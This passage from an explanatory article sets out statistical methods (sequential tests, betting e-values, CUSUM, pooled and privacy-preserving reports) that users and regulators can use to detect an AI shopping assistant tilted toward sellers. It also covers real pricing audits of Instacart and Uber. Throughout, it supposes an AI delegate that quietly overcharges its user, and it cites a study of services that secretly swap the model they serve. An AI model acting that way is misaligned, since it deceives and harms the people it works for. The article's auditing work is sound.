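| Test | Average purchases if tilted | Average purchases if loyal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 9,900 (33 years) | 9,900 (33 years) |
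| Wald's test | 6,100 (20 years) | 4,300 (14 years) |

The savings are 38% and 57%. Wang (2026) proves that when the two error rates are equal, a sequential test of this kind saves between 36% and 75% on average, so the shopping example is fairly typical. Wald and Wolfowitz had already shown that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whether or not the tilt is there. Surprisingly, this means that even a test that takes longer over loyal assistants can't catch tilted ones sooner on average.

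It also means that a user who wants an answer sooner can't get one by choosing a better stopping rule. Twenty years is better than 33, but the number of purchases needed still grows with the inverse square of the tilt. And 20 years is an average, so some records will take longer than the fixed test would have.

Wald's limits are approximate because the ratio usually overshoots them slightly. Fischer and Ramdas note that the actual false alarm rate could be as high as α/(1 − β), which is 6.25% here. They correct the test by adjusting each step so that the ratio doesn't overshoot. For a tilt this small the correction makes little difference, since one purchase typically moves the ratio by only 2% or 3%.

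In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) used this method to audit models that predict whether a person has a high income. They tested whether the rate of positive predictions differed between men and women by more than a tolerance of five percentage points. They used Wald's limits for error rates of 5% and 20%, a version of the likelihood ratio suited to ranges of possible gaps, and at most 4,000 queries. They repeated each audit 20 times.

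When the true gap was 17 points, every audit found the violation, after about 190 queries on average. When the gap was nine points, the average rose to about 2,350 queries, and five of the 20 audits ran out of budget without an answer. Related audits looked only at people who actually had high incomes. The gap there was 7.5 points, and 16 of the 20 audits were inconclusive.

A fixed test that used all the available data got the right answer every time in these three cases. That result means little in the last case, because the test used the entire pool of data from which Pitsiorlas and colleagues had calculated the right answer. Still, as the formula predicts, audits of large gaps stop early, and audits of gaps near the tolerance mostly use up the budget.

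### Betting against the delegate

Wald's test ends when the user clears the assistant, but a user may prefer to keep watching for as long as they use the assistant. An *anytime-valid test* allows this because its false alarm rate holds however often the user checks and whenever they stop.

One way to build such a test is with imaginary bets. The user starts with $1 and, before each purchase, bets part of it that the assistant will overpay. The user's wealth tends to grow if the assistant is biased, but if it is unbiased, the bets are fair and the user can get rich only by luck.

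Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, brought this method to fairness audits. They compare a model's outputs for two groups of people and multiply the wealth at each step by 1 + λ × (difference between the groups). The number λ sets the size of the bet, and the auditor has to choose it before seeing the outputs. For the shopping assistant, the difference becomes the overpayment x in dollars:

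new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λx)

The best λ for a 50-cent tilt is about δ/σ² = 0.50/400 = 0.00125, so the user gains 0.125% for each dollar overpaid and loses the same for each dollar saved. Here are four purchases:

| Purchase | Overpayment | Multiply by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | $1.0000 |
| 1 | $40 | 1.05000 | $1.0500 |
| 2 | −$15 | 0.98125 | $1.0303 |
| 3 | $5 | 1.00625 | $1.0368 |
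| 4 | −$25 | 0.96875 | $1.0044 |

The user flags the assistant if the wealth ever reaches $20, which is 1/α for a false alarm rate of 5%. The chance that a fair game ever turns $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. Otherwise, a player who stopped at $20 would leave with more than $1 on average, and the game would not be fair. This bound, called *Ville's inequality*, holds however long the record grows, so the user can check after every purchase without raising the false alarm rate above 5%.

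The test is valid if a loyal assistant's average overpayment is zero or less, whatever has happened before, and the wealth stays positive. Costs don't have to follow a bell curve. With λ = 0.00125, the wealth could only go negative if a single purchase saved more than $800, which can't happen on items with a fair price below that. The current wealth is called an *e-value*, and the sequence of these values is an *e-process*. A wealth of $8 is some evidence of a tilt, and the user can carry on betting from there next year, which an ordinary P value does not allow.

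The freedom to keep checking has a price. Under a 50-cent tilt, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about d²/2 per purchase, so it takes on average

2 × ln(20) / d² ≈ 6.0/d²

or about 9,600 purchases (32 years), to reach $20. That sounds like the fixed test, but the average hides a wide spread. After 9,900 purchases the betting test has caught about 66% of tilted assistants instead of 80%. It reaches 80% after about 13,700 purchases, or 46 years. In return it misses no tilted assistant forever, if the user can wait. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that a test with both of these guarantees can't have a lower average than this.

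### Not knowing the size of the tilt

The user chose λ for a tilt of 50 cents. Overestimating the tilt is more dangerous than underestimating it. If the user bets as though the tilt were 25 cents, the average wait rises from 32 years to about 43. If they bet as though it were $1, the wealth has no tendency to grow, because the losses from betting too much cancel the gains.

A simple remedy is to divide the starting dollar into five accounts of 20 cents and bet each on a different tilt, such as 25 cents, 50 cents, $1, $2 and $5. The $5 account only works if no purchase saves more than $80. The user flags the assistant when the accounts together reach $20. If the true tilt is 50 cents and the other accounts contribute nothing, the account betting on it has to grow a hundredfold instead of twentyfold, which takes about 14,700 purchases, or 49 years. For a $5 tilt, splitting the dollar raises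 the wait from roughly 100 purchases to 150.

Chugg and colleagues instead adjust λ as they go, starting with no bet and then betting more heavily in whichever direction the past differences point, up to half the wealth. They show that the average wait is at most of the order of log(1/(Δ²α))/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the groups. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the tilt could be arbitrarily small, the wait for any test of this kind must sometimes include the same log log factor as the test for a coin of unknown bias. The time this adds is modest compared with the wait caused by the tilt being small.

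Chugg and colleagues compared betting with a conventional test repeated after each new batch of data. Their datasets included credit defaults, with a gap of about three percentage points between groups, and health insurance, with a gap of about six. Without a correction for repeated testing, the conventional test was occasionally faster than betting, but only at settings where it also flagged fair models as unfair about half the time or more. When they halved the significance level after each batch to limit these false alarms, the conventional test was usually slower.

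### Choosing where to look

Betting also lets the user decide what to examine next based on what they have already seen. Zhou and colleagues use this to look for categories of question that an AI system answers badly. After each answer, the auditor chooses a category and bets that the system will fail there. In a simulation with science questions, the researchers made the system worse at chemistry. An auditor who already knew the weak category could demonstrate the weakness with as few as 15 to 25 answers, while auditors who had to find it needed more.

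This matters for shopping because a tilt may not be spread evenly. If one purchase in ten is electrical, an extra $5 on every electrical item averages 50 cents per purchase, the same tilt as before. But among electrical purchases alone, d is 0.25, so a fixed test needs only 99 of them. The user makes 30 a year, so the test would take a little over three years instead of 33.

The user has to name the category before looking at the record. Searching ten categories for the worst one and then testing it is another form of peeking. To test all ten by betting, the user could split the dollar into ten accounts, one per category, and wait for the total to reach $20. The electrical account would need to grow two-hundredfold, which takes roughly 180 purchases, or six years. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) covers the general problem of testing many streams of data.

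None of this helps when the difference is small everywhere. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) applies betting and Wald's test to services that pass users' requests to an AI model but may secretly send some to a different one. In simulations with 30% of requests diverted and a limit of 200 queries, the betting test stopped early when the substitute was easy to recognise. When it was hard, the test raised an alarm in 0.95% of cases, compared with 0.45% for honest services. A user trying to detect a 50-cent tilt from a year of purchases is in much the same situation.

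### A delegate that changes

An assistant may be loyal for years and then start to favour a seller, perhaps because its developer signs a contract. The tests described so far detect this change poorly, because the loyal years still count as evidence against bias.

A user who bets on a $5 tilt throughout loses wealth during the loyal years, and after ten of them has only a tiny fraction of a cent left. If a $5 tilt then begins, the user has to win back those losses before the wealth can grow to $20, which takes more than ten years. A new user would discover the same tilt in about four months.

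The usual solution is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for monitoring factory production. The user keeps a running score that never falls below zero:

new score = max(0, old score + x − K)

Here x is the latest overpayment and K is half the tilt the user wants to detect. For a 50-cent tilt, K is 25 cents, and the four purchases from the betting example give scores of $39.75, $24.50, $29.25 and $4.00. If the fifth purchase saved $10, the score would be −$6.25, so the user resets it to zero. The reset keeps the assistant from building up credit for past savings, so a new tilt starts to count almost immediately.

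The user raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Any threshold will eventually produce a false alarm, so the user chooses how long a loyal assistant should run, on average, before that happens. If the user chooses 100 years, a $5 tilt triggers the alarm after an average of about 190 purchases, or seven to eight months, no matter how long the assistant was loyal beforehand. For a 50-cent tilt, the threshold is about $2,000 and the average delay is about 17 years.

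Seventeen years is shorter than any earlier figure for the 50-cent tilt, but the false alarm rates are not comparable. With an average of one false alarm per century, about 40% of loyal assistants would trigger one within 50 years. CUSUM suits a user who will investigate when an alarm occurs and can accept an occasional false one.

Zhou and colleagues describe a way to watch for changes while keeping the total false alarm rate at 5%. The user holds back part of the starting dollar and opens a new bet at regular intervals. Suppose the user divides the dollar into 40 stakes of 2.5 cents, one for each year. If a $5 tilt began in year 11, that year's stake would take roughly 220 purchases to grow to $20, which is a little slower than CUSUM and far faster than the single bet. But with a 50-cent tilt, the stake would take about 71 years to reach $20, longer than the single bet would need to recover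 from ten loyal years. Dividing the dollar is only worthwhile if the tilt is large enough to find quickly.

### What a single user can do

A user with 300 purchases a year can find large biases and put an upper limit on moderate ones, but can't rule out small ones. Even after 50 years of records showing an average overpayment of zero, the upper limit on that average would still be 27 cents.

A user needs less evidence to choose between two assistants than to meet these standards of proof. If switching is free, it makes sense to prefer the assistant with the better record even when the difference is far from statistically significant. Suppose the user alternates between a loyal assistant and one with a 50-cent tilt, then keeps whichever did better. They would choose the loyal one 59% of the time after a year and 75% of the time after ten years. With a $5 tilt, they would choose the loyal one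 98% of the time after one year.

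## What pooling the records of many users adds

Detecting a 50-cent tilt takes about 9,900 purchases, which is 33 years of shopping for one user. If one assistant shops for many people, they can reach that number sooner by combining their records and running a single test.

### Replacing years with users

Suppose m users contribute n purchases each. The average overpayment across all mn purchases has a standard error of σ/√(mn). The test statistic is the average divided by this standard error, and if the assistant has a tilt of δ, its expected value is

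δ / (σ/√(mn)) = √(mn) × d

The test reaches 80% power when this value is 2.487, which again gives mn = 6.18/d². Only the product of m and n matters, so one year of purchases from each of 33 users can reveal the same tilt as 33 years of purchases from one user.

| Users, with one year each | Purchases | Expected test statistic for a 50-cent tilt | Chance of detecting it | Smallest tilt detectable with 80% power |
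|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.43 | 11% | $2.87 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 1.4 | 39% | $0.91 |
| 33 | 9,900 | 2.5 | 80% | $0.50 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 4.3 | over 99% | $0.29 |
| 10,000 | 3 million | 43 | over 99% | $0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 300 million | 433 | over 99% | $0.003 |

A million users make about 570 purchases a minute, so they produce the necessary 9,900 in about 17 minutes.

Pooling also makes a stricter test practical. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise the number of users needed from 33 to 83. With a million users, it would raise the time needed from 17 minutes to 43.

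Pooling helps most with decisions that people rarely make, such as selling a home. Detecting the 3.7% shortfall that Levitt and Syverson found takes about 130 sales, which a busy estate agency might handle in one year.

The formula assumes that every user has the same tilt, that one user's luck is independent of another's, and that the benchmark is right on average. In a pool of 300 million purchases, a benchmark just one cent too low would make a loyal assistant fail. Users' luck is not independent when a cost hits many of them at once, such as a rise in delivery fees. The assumption of equal tilt did not hold in a large experiment with coins, which lets us see how much a violation affects the result.

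### Pooling 350,757 coin flips

According to a physical model of coin tossing, a coin flipped by hand lands on the side it started from about 51% of the time because it wobbles in the air. *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 350,757 coin flips by 48 people, who filmed themselves. The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8%.

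Detecting a bias of 0.77 percentage points takes about 26,000 flips by the formula for choices, 1.55/ε². The person who flipped the most in the experiment made 20,100 flips and got 50.5%, which is not significantly above half. Only 15 of the 48 people had a significant bias in their own records by the usual one-sided test, but the pooled average was 9.1 standard errors above 50%.

In the same flips, coins landed heads 50.0% of the time, as they should if the participants had recorded the results properly. But the participants knew which hypothesis they were testing, so some could have influenced their flips, although Bartoš and colleagues consider this unlikely.

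Most people's coins landed on the starting side in 49% to 52% of flips, but one person's did in 60%. When Bartoš and colleagues assumed that everyone had the same bias, their 95% interval for the probability of landing on the starting side was 50.6% to 50.9%. When they allowed the bias to vary from person to person, the interval widened to 50.5% to 51.5%. The estimate also rose from 50.8% to 51.0%, because the second analysis gave less weight to the people who had flipped the most, and the people with the strongest biases had flipped relatively little.

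The *Bayes factor* fell much further, from about 10¹⁷ under the assumption of a common bias to 2,359 after allowing for differences. It measures how many times more probable the data are if there is a bias of roughly the predicted size than if there is none, and 2,359 is still very strong evidence. The fall looks dramatic because this kind of evidence grows exponentially with the square of the test statistic. For a result z standard errors from the null hypothesis, the largest possible likelihood ratio is e^(z²/2). That is about 10¹⁸ for z = 9.1 and about 3,400 for z = 4.0, the value that Bartoš and colleagues obtained from a conventional analysis that allowed for differences.

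### What differences between users cost

If people's biases have a standard deviation of τ, the standard error of the pooled average becomes

√(τ²/m + σ²/(mn))

More flips per person reduce only the second term, while more people reduce both. In the coin experiment, τ was 1.56 percentage points, so with 48 people the first term alone gives a standard error of 0.23 points. The randomness of the flips contributed only 0.08 points. More flips by the same 48 people could not have brought the total standard error below 0.23 points.

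The next table gives the number of people needed for 80% power. It uses an average bias of 0.98 points and a τ of 1.56 points, the estimates from the analysis that allowed for differences.

| Flips per person | People needed | Total flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,620 | 16,200 |
| 100 | 177 | 17,700 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 32,000 |
| 10,000 | 18 | 180,000 |

Collecting a few flips from each of many people is therefore much more efficient. In an informal replication cited by Bartoš and colleagues, 820 people each flipped a coin ten times. The coins landed on their starting side 50.9% of the time, which is close to the main result but not quite statistically significant with only 8,200 flips.

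Another drawback of long records was that the bias shrank as people kept flipping. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that it started at about 51.5% and that around 10,000 flips might be enough to almost eliminate it, although tiredness could also explain the decline. One person flipping for years would have been measuring a disappearing bias. One user's long record of purchases has a similar problem if the developer keeps replacing the model, whereas pooled records can be used to test the current version.

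Suppose the shopping assistant's tilt still averages 50 cents but varies between users with a standard deviation of 80 cents, about the same ratio as for the coins. With one year of records per user, the number of users needed rises from 33 to 49. For a million users over 17 minutes, the variation makes almost no difference, because hardly anyone makes more than one purchase in that time.

Whether an analyst should allow for these differences depends on the claim. The simple test is enough to show that the assistant was tilted for someone in the pool, because if the assistant is loyal to everyone, the tilt doesn't vary and the test has the correct false alarm rate. To estimate the average tilt for all of the assistant's users, including those outside the pool, the analyst needs the wider interval.

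### How much each user has to share

Users can pool their data without sharing their private purchase records. If each user sends only their total overpayment and number of purchases, analysts can calculate exactly the same average overpayment per purchase as they would from the full records. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the Neyman–Pearson argument implies that nothing else in the records would improve the test. But with only these totals, analysts can't correct the benchmark later or look at electrical goods separately.

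Users who have been betting against the assistant can share their current wealth instead. If each started with $1 and chance affects their bets independently, they can multiply their wealth together and flag the assistant when the product reaches 20. For a 50-cent tilt, 32 users have about an even chance of reaching 20 after one year.

A single bit from each user is nearly as good. Suppose each user reports only whether their year came out worse than the benchmark. If the assistant is loyal, half of them should say yes. If it has a 50-cent tilt, a user's average overpayment is centred 0.433 standard errors above zero, so the probability of a yes is

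Φ(0.433) = 66.7%

This is the same as testing a coin with a bias of ε = 0.167, so the number of users needed is

m = 1.55 / 0.167² ≈ 55

Having each user send only one bit raises the number of users needed from 33 to 55. For smaller tilts, the ratio approaches π/2, or about 1.57, because a bell curve has a height of 1/√(2π) at its centre, and that height determines how many users a small shift moves across the benchmark. *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (2017) proves that when each person sends one bit about a bell-shaped measurement, estimating the average always requires at least this many times as many people. *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* (2019) expresses the same factor as a reduction in the effective sample size.

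One bit per user per year is almost as informative as one bit per purchase. If users reported whether each of their 300 purchases was worse than the benchmark, the pool would still need 52 users. Reporting whether their own one-year test was significant would be less useful. About 5% of users with a loyal assistant would report a significant result, compared with 11% of users with a tilted one, and it would take about 100 users to tell those rates apart.

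The one-bit test assumes that users with loyal assistants have a bad year half the time, which is not true if costs are very skewed. In the earlier example, where one purchase in 1,000 goes wrong and costs $1,000, most users have no such accident in a given year and do better than average. Only about 40% of users with a loyal assistant would report a bad year. A 50-cent tilt would raise that to about 50%, so comparing the pooled reports with an even split would not reveal it. Whoever runs the test would first have to work out how often users with loyal assistants report a bad year.

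Even one honest bit reveals something about a user. *Randomised response* hides it by having the user's device sometimes send the opposite answer. The standard measure of protection is the *local differential privacy* parameter. With a parameter of 1, any report is at most e, or 2.72, times as probable from a user with one true answer as from a user with the other. *Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with the Subsampled and Aggregated Randomized Response Mechanism* (2022) gives the corresponding probability of sending the true answer:

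e / (1 + e) = 73.1%

The device sends the false answer the other 26.9% of the time. A loyal assistant still produces an even split of reports, but the tilted assistant's excess of bad years shrinks:

0.167 × (0.731 − 0.269) = 0.077

The pool then needs

m = 1.55 / 0.077² ≈ 260

*Locally Private Hypothesis Testing* (2018) describes the general effect, which moves the two hypotheses closer together by a known formula. According to a theorem in *Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Local Differential Privacy and Communication Constraints* (2023), no other method with the same privacy guarantee does better once each user has reduced their record to a yes or a no.

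| What each user sends after one year | Users needed to detect a 50-cent tilt |
|---|---|
| Total overpayment and number of purchases | 33 |
| Whether the year was worse than the benchmark | 55 |
| The same bit, randomised with privacy parameter 2 | 95 |
| Parameter 1 | 260 |
| Parameter 0.5 | 920 |
| Parameter 0.1 | 22,000 |

With a parameter of 0.1, the device sends the true answer only 52.5% of the time, so a report reveals almost nothing about the user who sent it. A service with a million users could still easily find 22,000. The protection weakens if users report repeatedly, because the parameters add up. Ten yearly reports with a parameter of 1 guarantee no more privacy than one report with a parameter of 10.

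### Who holds the records

The assistant's supplier already has the largest pool of records. It could test every new version within an hour of release, but it has little reason to publish an unfavourable result. Robinhood's staff, for example, discovered their customers' losses long before the public did.

A regulator can demand a supplier's data. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered nine companies, including Uber, Instacart and Walmart, to explain how they set prices and, in some cases, workers' pay. James (2026) reports in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that the companies have 45 days to respond and that the FTC can ask a court to enforce the orders. The FTC wants to know whether people pay different prices for the same product because of their personal data. But it has asked for the companies' inputs, tools and procedures, which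 may not be enough to test for a small bias without the individual transactions.

Researchers can sometimes obtain data through the law. The EU's Digital Services Act provides for access to data from very large platforms, and New York and Chicago publish records of ride-hailing trips. Otherwise they need volunteers, who may not be typical users. Two recent investigations relied on volunteers, one using screenshots and the other using legal requests for personal data.

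### Instacart's grocery prices

Instacart is an American service that sells groceries from other companies' shops. *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), by the advocacy and journalism groups Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, describes five tests of Instacart's prices at Safeway and Target shops in September 2025. In each test, volunteers opened Instacart at the same time, chose the same shop and put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets. Of the 437 people who sent in prices, 193 provided usable records.

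About 74% of the items had more than one price. For these items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and in some cases 23%. At one Safeway in Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, depending on the shopper.

This test needed very little statistical analysis. Everyone was looking at the same item in the same shop at the same moment, which removed most of the ordinary variation in prices, so two different prices were enough to prove a difference. A shopper acting alone would have seen only one price and had nothing to compare it with.

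The pooled records did not supply a loyal benchmark, so the investigation could measure how prices differed between shoppers but not whether they were biased against shoppers overall. Instacart said that it assigned shoppers to price tests at random and that most saw the standard price. If that standard price was fair, some shoppers paid too much and others got a discount, and the average bias could have been zero. If the lowest price was the fair one, 92% of the shoppers in the Seattle test were overcharged.

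Comparing shoppers with each other would also miss a markup that everyone paid. Instacart acknowledged that it took Target's public prices and added a charge to cover its own costs. Someone would have to compare Instacart's prices with Target's to measure that charge, and then decide how much of it was reasonable payment for the service.

Groundwork Collaborative calculated that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. That is 7% of Instacart's estimate of such a household's annual spending, and 7% appears to be the typical gap between the cheapest and most expensive baskets. A household would therefore lose $1,200 only if it always got the most expensive basket instead of the cheapest. The average shopper lost less. At a Target in Ohio, where the gap was 7%, the reported shares of shoppers at each price imply that the average basket cost about 2% more than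 the cheapest.

The investigators found no significant link between the prices and shoppers' age, race, gender, income or use of Instacart. This is consistent with random assignment, but the sample was too small to exclude a slight link. If basket prices varied as much everywhere as they did in Ohio, a comparison of two equal halves of the 193 shoppers would have had at least an 80% chance of detecting a price difference only if it was about 0.9% or more.

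Instacart ended the tests on 22 December 2025 (Fortune, *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay*, 2025). According to Consumer Reports, New York's attorney general then asked the company for more detail about how it set prices. Instacart's records of which prices each shopper was assigned, and what they bought, would show what the tests cost shoppers far more precisely than 193 sets of screenshots.

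### Uber's share of the fare

Uber sets both the passenger's fare and the driver's pay, so drivers depend on it to sell their work on fair terms. In Britain it used to keep a fixed share of each fare, first 20% and later 25%. In 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, which lets the fare and the driver's pay vary separately, and drivers could no longer see what passengers had paid.

European and British law gives people a right to copies of their personal data. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with a group that had used this right on behalf of Uber drivers. They pooled the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024, and calculated Uber's share by matching fares to payments.

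They had a better benchmark than the Instacart investigators, because Uber had advertised its 25% commission. After the change, Uber's average share was still 25%, as the company had claimed. But its median share was 29%, and on some trips it kept more than half the fare. On others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

An average share of 25% per trip can still leave drivers worse off than the old 25% commission, because Uber took a larger share of expensive trips. Suppose it keeps 15% of a £10 fare and 35% of a £40 fare. Its average share is 25%, but it keeps £15.50 of the £50, or 31%, compared with £12.50 under the old commission. A driver's tilt is an amount of money, so the old commission should be compared with Uber's share of all the money passengers paid. If the average across trips was 25% and the share rose with the fare, Uber's share of the total must have been higher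 than 25%.

The study therefore found evidence of a tilt relative to the old commission, though its size depends on two choices. Binns and colleagues used fares before promotional discounts, which makes Uber's share look larger than if they had used what passengers paid. They also took 25% as the normal rate, and the tilt would be five percentage points larger if measured against the 20% that Uber charged until 2021.

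Their other figures are differences between two periods. Uber's revenue per hour of driving, after paying the driver, rose by 38%, from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24. The earlier period included the pandemic, and Binns and colleagues adjusted pay for inflation but don't mention doing the same for these amounts. Even with a fixed 25% commission, Uber's revenue per hour would have risen if fares had.

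Drivers' hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for work, fell from £22.20 to £19.06 after adjusting for inflation. Among the 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. If each driver is treated as a one-bit report of whether pay rose or fell, the split is more than six standard errors from even, so individual drivers' luck can't explain it. But all 114 drivers faced the same changes in passenger demand and in the number of competing drivers, and Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay. The University of Oxford (2025) nevertheless announced that dynamic pricing had led to lower earnings. Uber rejected the study, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025).

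## How pooled data can miss a tilt or invent one

Pooling more users' records may not make a tilt easier to find, or it may produce strong but false evidence of a tilt in a loyal assistant. This can happen when the same chance events affect many users, when the records they contribute are unrepresentative, or when the tilt differs from user to user.

### Noise that everyone shares

Suppose a fuel surcharge raises every user's delivery fee on the same day. Part of the noise in each purchase is then common to all of them. If ρ is the correlation between two users' outcomes, the shared part makes up a fraction ρ of the variance. The average of N purchases, one from each user, has a variance of

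σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Adding users reduces only the second term. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective sample size:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

This can't exceed 1/ρ, however many users join.

| Correlation between users | Standard deviation of the shared part | Effective sample size of a million users | Smallest tilt detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 1,000,000 | $0.05 |
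| 0.0001 | $0.20 | 9,900 | $0.50 |
| 0.001 | $0.63 | 999 | $1.57 |
| 0.01 | $2.00 | 100 | $4.97 |

With a correlation of 0.01, a million purchases made on one day can't reliably reveal a tilt smaller than about $5. An analyst who overlooked the correlation would calculate a standard error of 2 cents and flag any average overpayment above 3.3 cents. Since the shared part typically moves the average up or down by $2, this test would flag a loyal assistant 49% of the time.

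One remedy is to collect data over more days. If the shared part changes independently from day to day, detecting a 50-cent tilt takes 6.18 × 2²/0.50², or about 99 days. The analyst should calculate the standard error from the variation between daily averages, because the variation between purchases on the same day does not reflect the shared part.

A faster remedy is to compare each purchase with what people who don't use the assistant paid for similar items on the same day. The surcharge raises both prices, so it cancels out. The comparison requires about 19,800 purchases from each group, as with any benchmark estimated from an equal number of purchases, and a million users make that many in 35 minutes. But both groups must face the same surcharge. If it is higher in the countryside and the assistant's users mostly live in cities, some shared noise remains, and even 20 cents of it matters,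 as the table shows. As with covariate adjustment, the comparison purchases must also come from outside the pool, or the comparison will remove the tilt along with the surcharge.

### Records from volunteers

Volunteers can report every price accurately and still give the wrong average, if people with bad purchases are more likely to volunteer. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the resulting error:

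error = r × √((1 − s)/s) × σ

Here s is the share of all purchases that people contribute to the pool, and r, which Meng calls the *data defect correlation*, is the correlation across all purchases between cost and being in the pool. The formula follows because the pool's average differs from the true average by the covariance between cost and being in the pool, divided by s. That covariance is r × σ × √(s(1 − s)), since a yes-or-no variable with a share s of yeses has a standard deviation of √(s(1 − s)).

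Suppose a million users of a loyal assistant have each made one purchase, and 10,000 of them contribute their data. If the 10,000 were a random sample, r would typically be about 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001. The formula then gives an error of 20 cents, which is the ordinary standard error. If people with bad purchases are slightly more likely to contribute, so that r is 0.005, the error is $1. The usual cut-off for 10,000 purchases is 33 cents, so the test would flag this loyal assistant almost every time.

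The 10,000 contributed purchases give an estimate only as accurate as one from about 400 random purchases. This effective sample size is s/((1 − s)r²), where s is the share of all purchases that are in the pool. The formula doesn't include the number of purchases, so with the same r, ten million purchases out of a billion would also be equivalent to only about 400 random ones.

Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. He guessed that all the polls in the last weeks before the election might together have reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. From the errors in a large election survey, he estimated an r of about −0.005 for Trump supporters, which means they were about 0.1 percentage points less likely to respond than other voters (roughly 0.95% against 1.05%). In a tied race, such a sample would put Trump at 47.5%. The 2.3 million responses would be about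 as accurate as 400 random ones, with a margin of error of about five percentage points, but an analyst who treated them as a random sample would report a margin of 0.06 points. As the sample grows, the reported interval narrows around the wrong value, which Meng calls the big data paradox.

Pollsters try to correct for this by giving more weight to people the sample under-represents. Meng shows that weighting often reduces the error but rarely brings r down to the level of a random sample, and that very uneven weights add further error. Weighting volunteers by age would not help if people with bad purchases volunteer more often within each age group.

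Covering more of the population works better. With the same r of 0.005, a pool containing 80% of all purchases would be off by only 5 cents. Meng compares a data set that covers 80% of a population with a 1% survey that has a 60% response rate. The larger data set is more accurate unless its r is more than about 26 times the survey's. A regulator with access to the supplier's full log could avoid the problem by drawing 9,900 purchases at random.

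Volunteers can also enrol first and contribute only their later purchases. Bad luck on past purchases may lead someone to join, but if their assistant is loyal, that bad luck does not make their next purchase more expensive. The organisers would still have to stop people from dropping out after good purchases.

### Complaints

Selection is strongest when people contribute because something went wrong. If users complained only about purchases that cost at least $40 too much, the average overpayment in complaints about a loyal assistant would be about $47.

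A more careful method, used in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), is to test whether a group's share of complaints exceeds its share of users by more than a chosen factor. This method can also wrongly flag a loyal delegate. Suppose a fifth of the assistant's users live in a city where a newspaper has criticised it, and they are twice as likely as other users to complain about a bad purchase. The city will produce a third of the complaints. If the analyst tests only whether this share is above a fifth, then with about 63 complaints there is an 80% chance of a false sign that the assistant treats the city worse.

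Dai and colleagues prove a bound that allows for this. If a group's share of reports is β times its share of users, and its rate of reports per harmful event is at most b times the average, then its rate of harm is at least β/b times the average. In their example, a group that files 1.75 times its expected share of reports and over-reports by at most 25% has at least 1.4 times the average rate of harm. For the city, both β and b are 1.67, so the bound is 1 and the complaints give no evidence of extra harm.

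Complaints alone don't reveal b. The analyst could estimate it by asking a random sample of users, inside and outside the city, whether they had a bad purchase and whether they complained.

### A tilt against only some users

Suppose the assistant overcharges 1% of its users by 50 cents per purchase and is loyal to the rest. The average tilt across the pool is only half a cent. In general, if the tilt affects a fraction f of users, the pooled test needs

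n = 6.18 / (f × d)²

If the tilt affects only a fraction f of users, detecting it in pooled data takes 1/f² times as many purchases as when it affects everyone. With f = 1%, that is about 99 million purchases, or a year of records from 330,000 users. An error of half a cent in the benchmark could also hide the tilt completely.

An analyst who knew which users to examine would need only 33 of them, and a random pool of 3,300 users would contain about 33 such users. The analyst could also compare these users' purchases with everyone else's, which cancels any benchmark error or shared noise that is the same for both groups.

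An analyst who doesn't know which group is affected can test many candidates, such as users of a certain phone or residents of a certain city. If the assistant is loyal and the analyst tests 1,000 groups at the 5% level, about 50 will look suspicious by chance. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 1,000 tests has a false alarm rate of 0.005%. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, even if the groups overlap.

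| Groups tested | Cut-off in standard errors | Purchases needed in the affected group | Users needed in that group, with one year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 9,900 | 33 |
| 10 | 2.58 | 18,700 | 62 |
| 1,000 | 3.89 | 35,800 | 119 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.33 | 60,900 | 203 |

Searching 1,000 groups takes about 3.6 times as much data from the affected group as testing that group alone. The amount needed grows slowly with the number of groups because extreme results are so rare under a bell curve that a slightly higher cut-off excludes most false alarms.

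Dai and colleagues tried such a search on US reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, using 29 groups defined by age and sex. They replayed the reports in order of arrival and looked for groups with more than twice their expected share. With a 10% overall false alarm rate, their betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, received by 23 March 2021. The Bonferroni correction raised the wealth needed for an alarm from $10 to $290 but delayed detection only slightly. Conditions were favourable because the researchers already knew to look at heart inflammation. They also had to estimate how many people in each group had been vaccinated by combining separate figures for age and sex.

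The search works less well if the list contains only a rough match for the affected group. If half the people in the closest group on the list are unaffected, the average tilt in that group is 25 cents and the test needs four times as many purchases from it.

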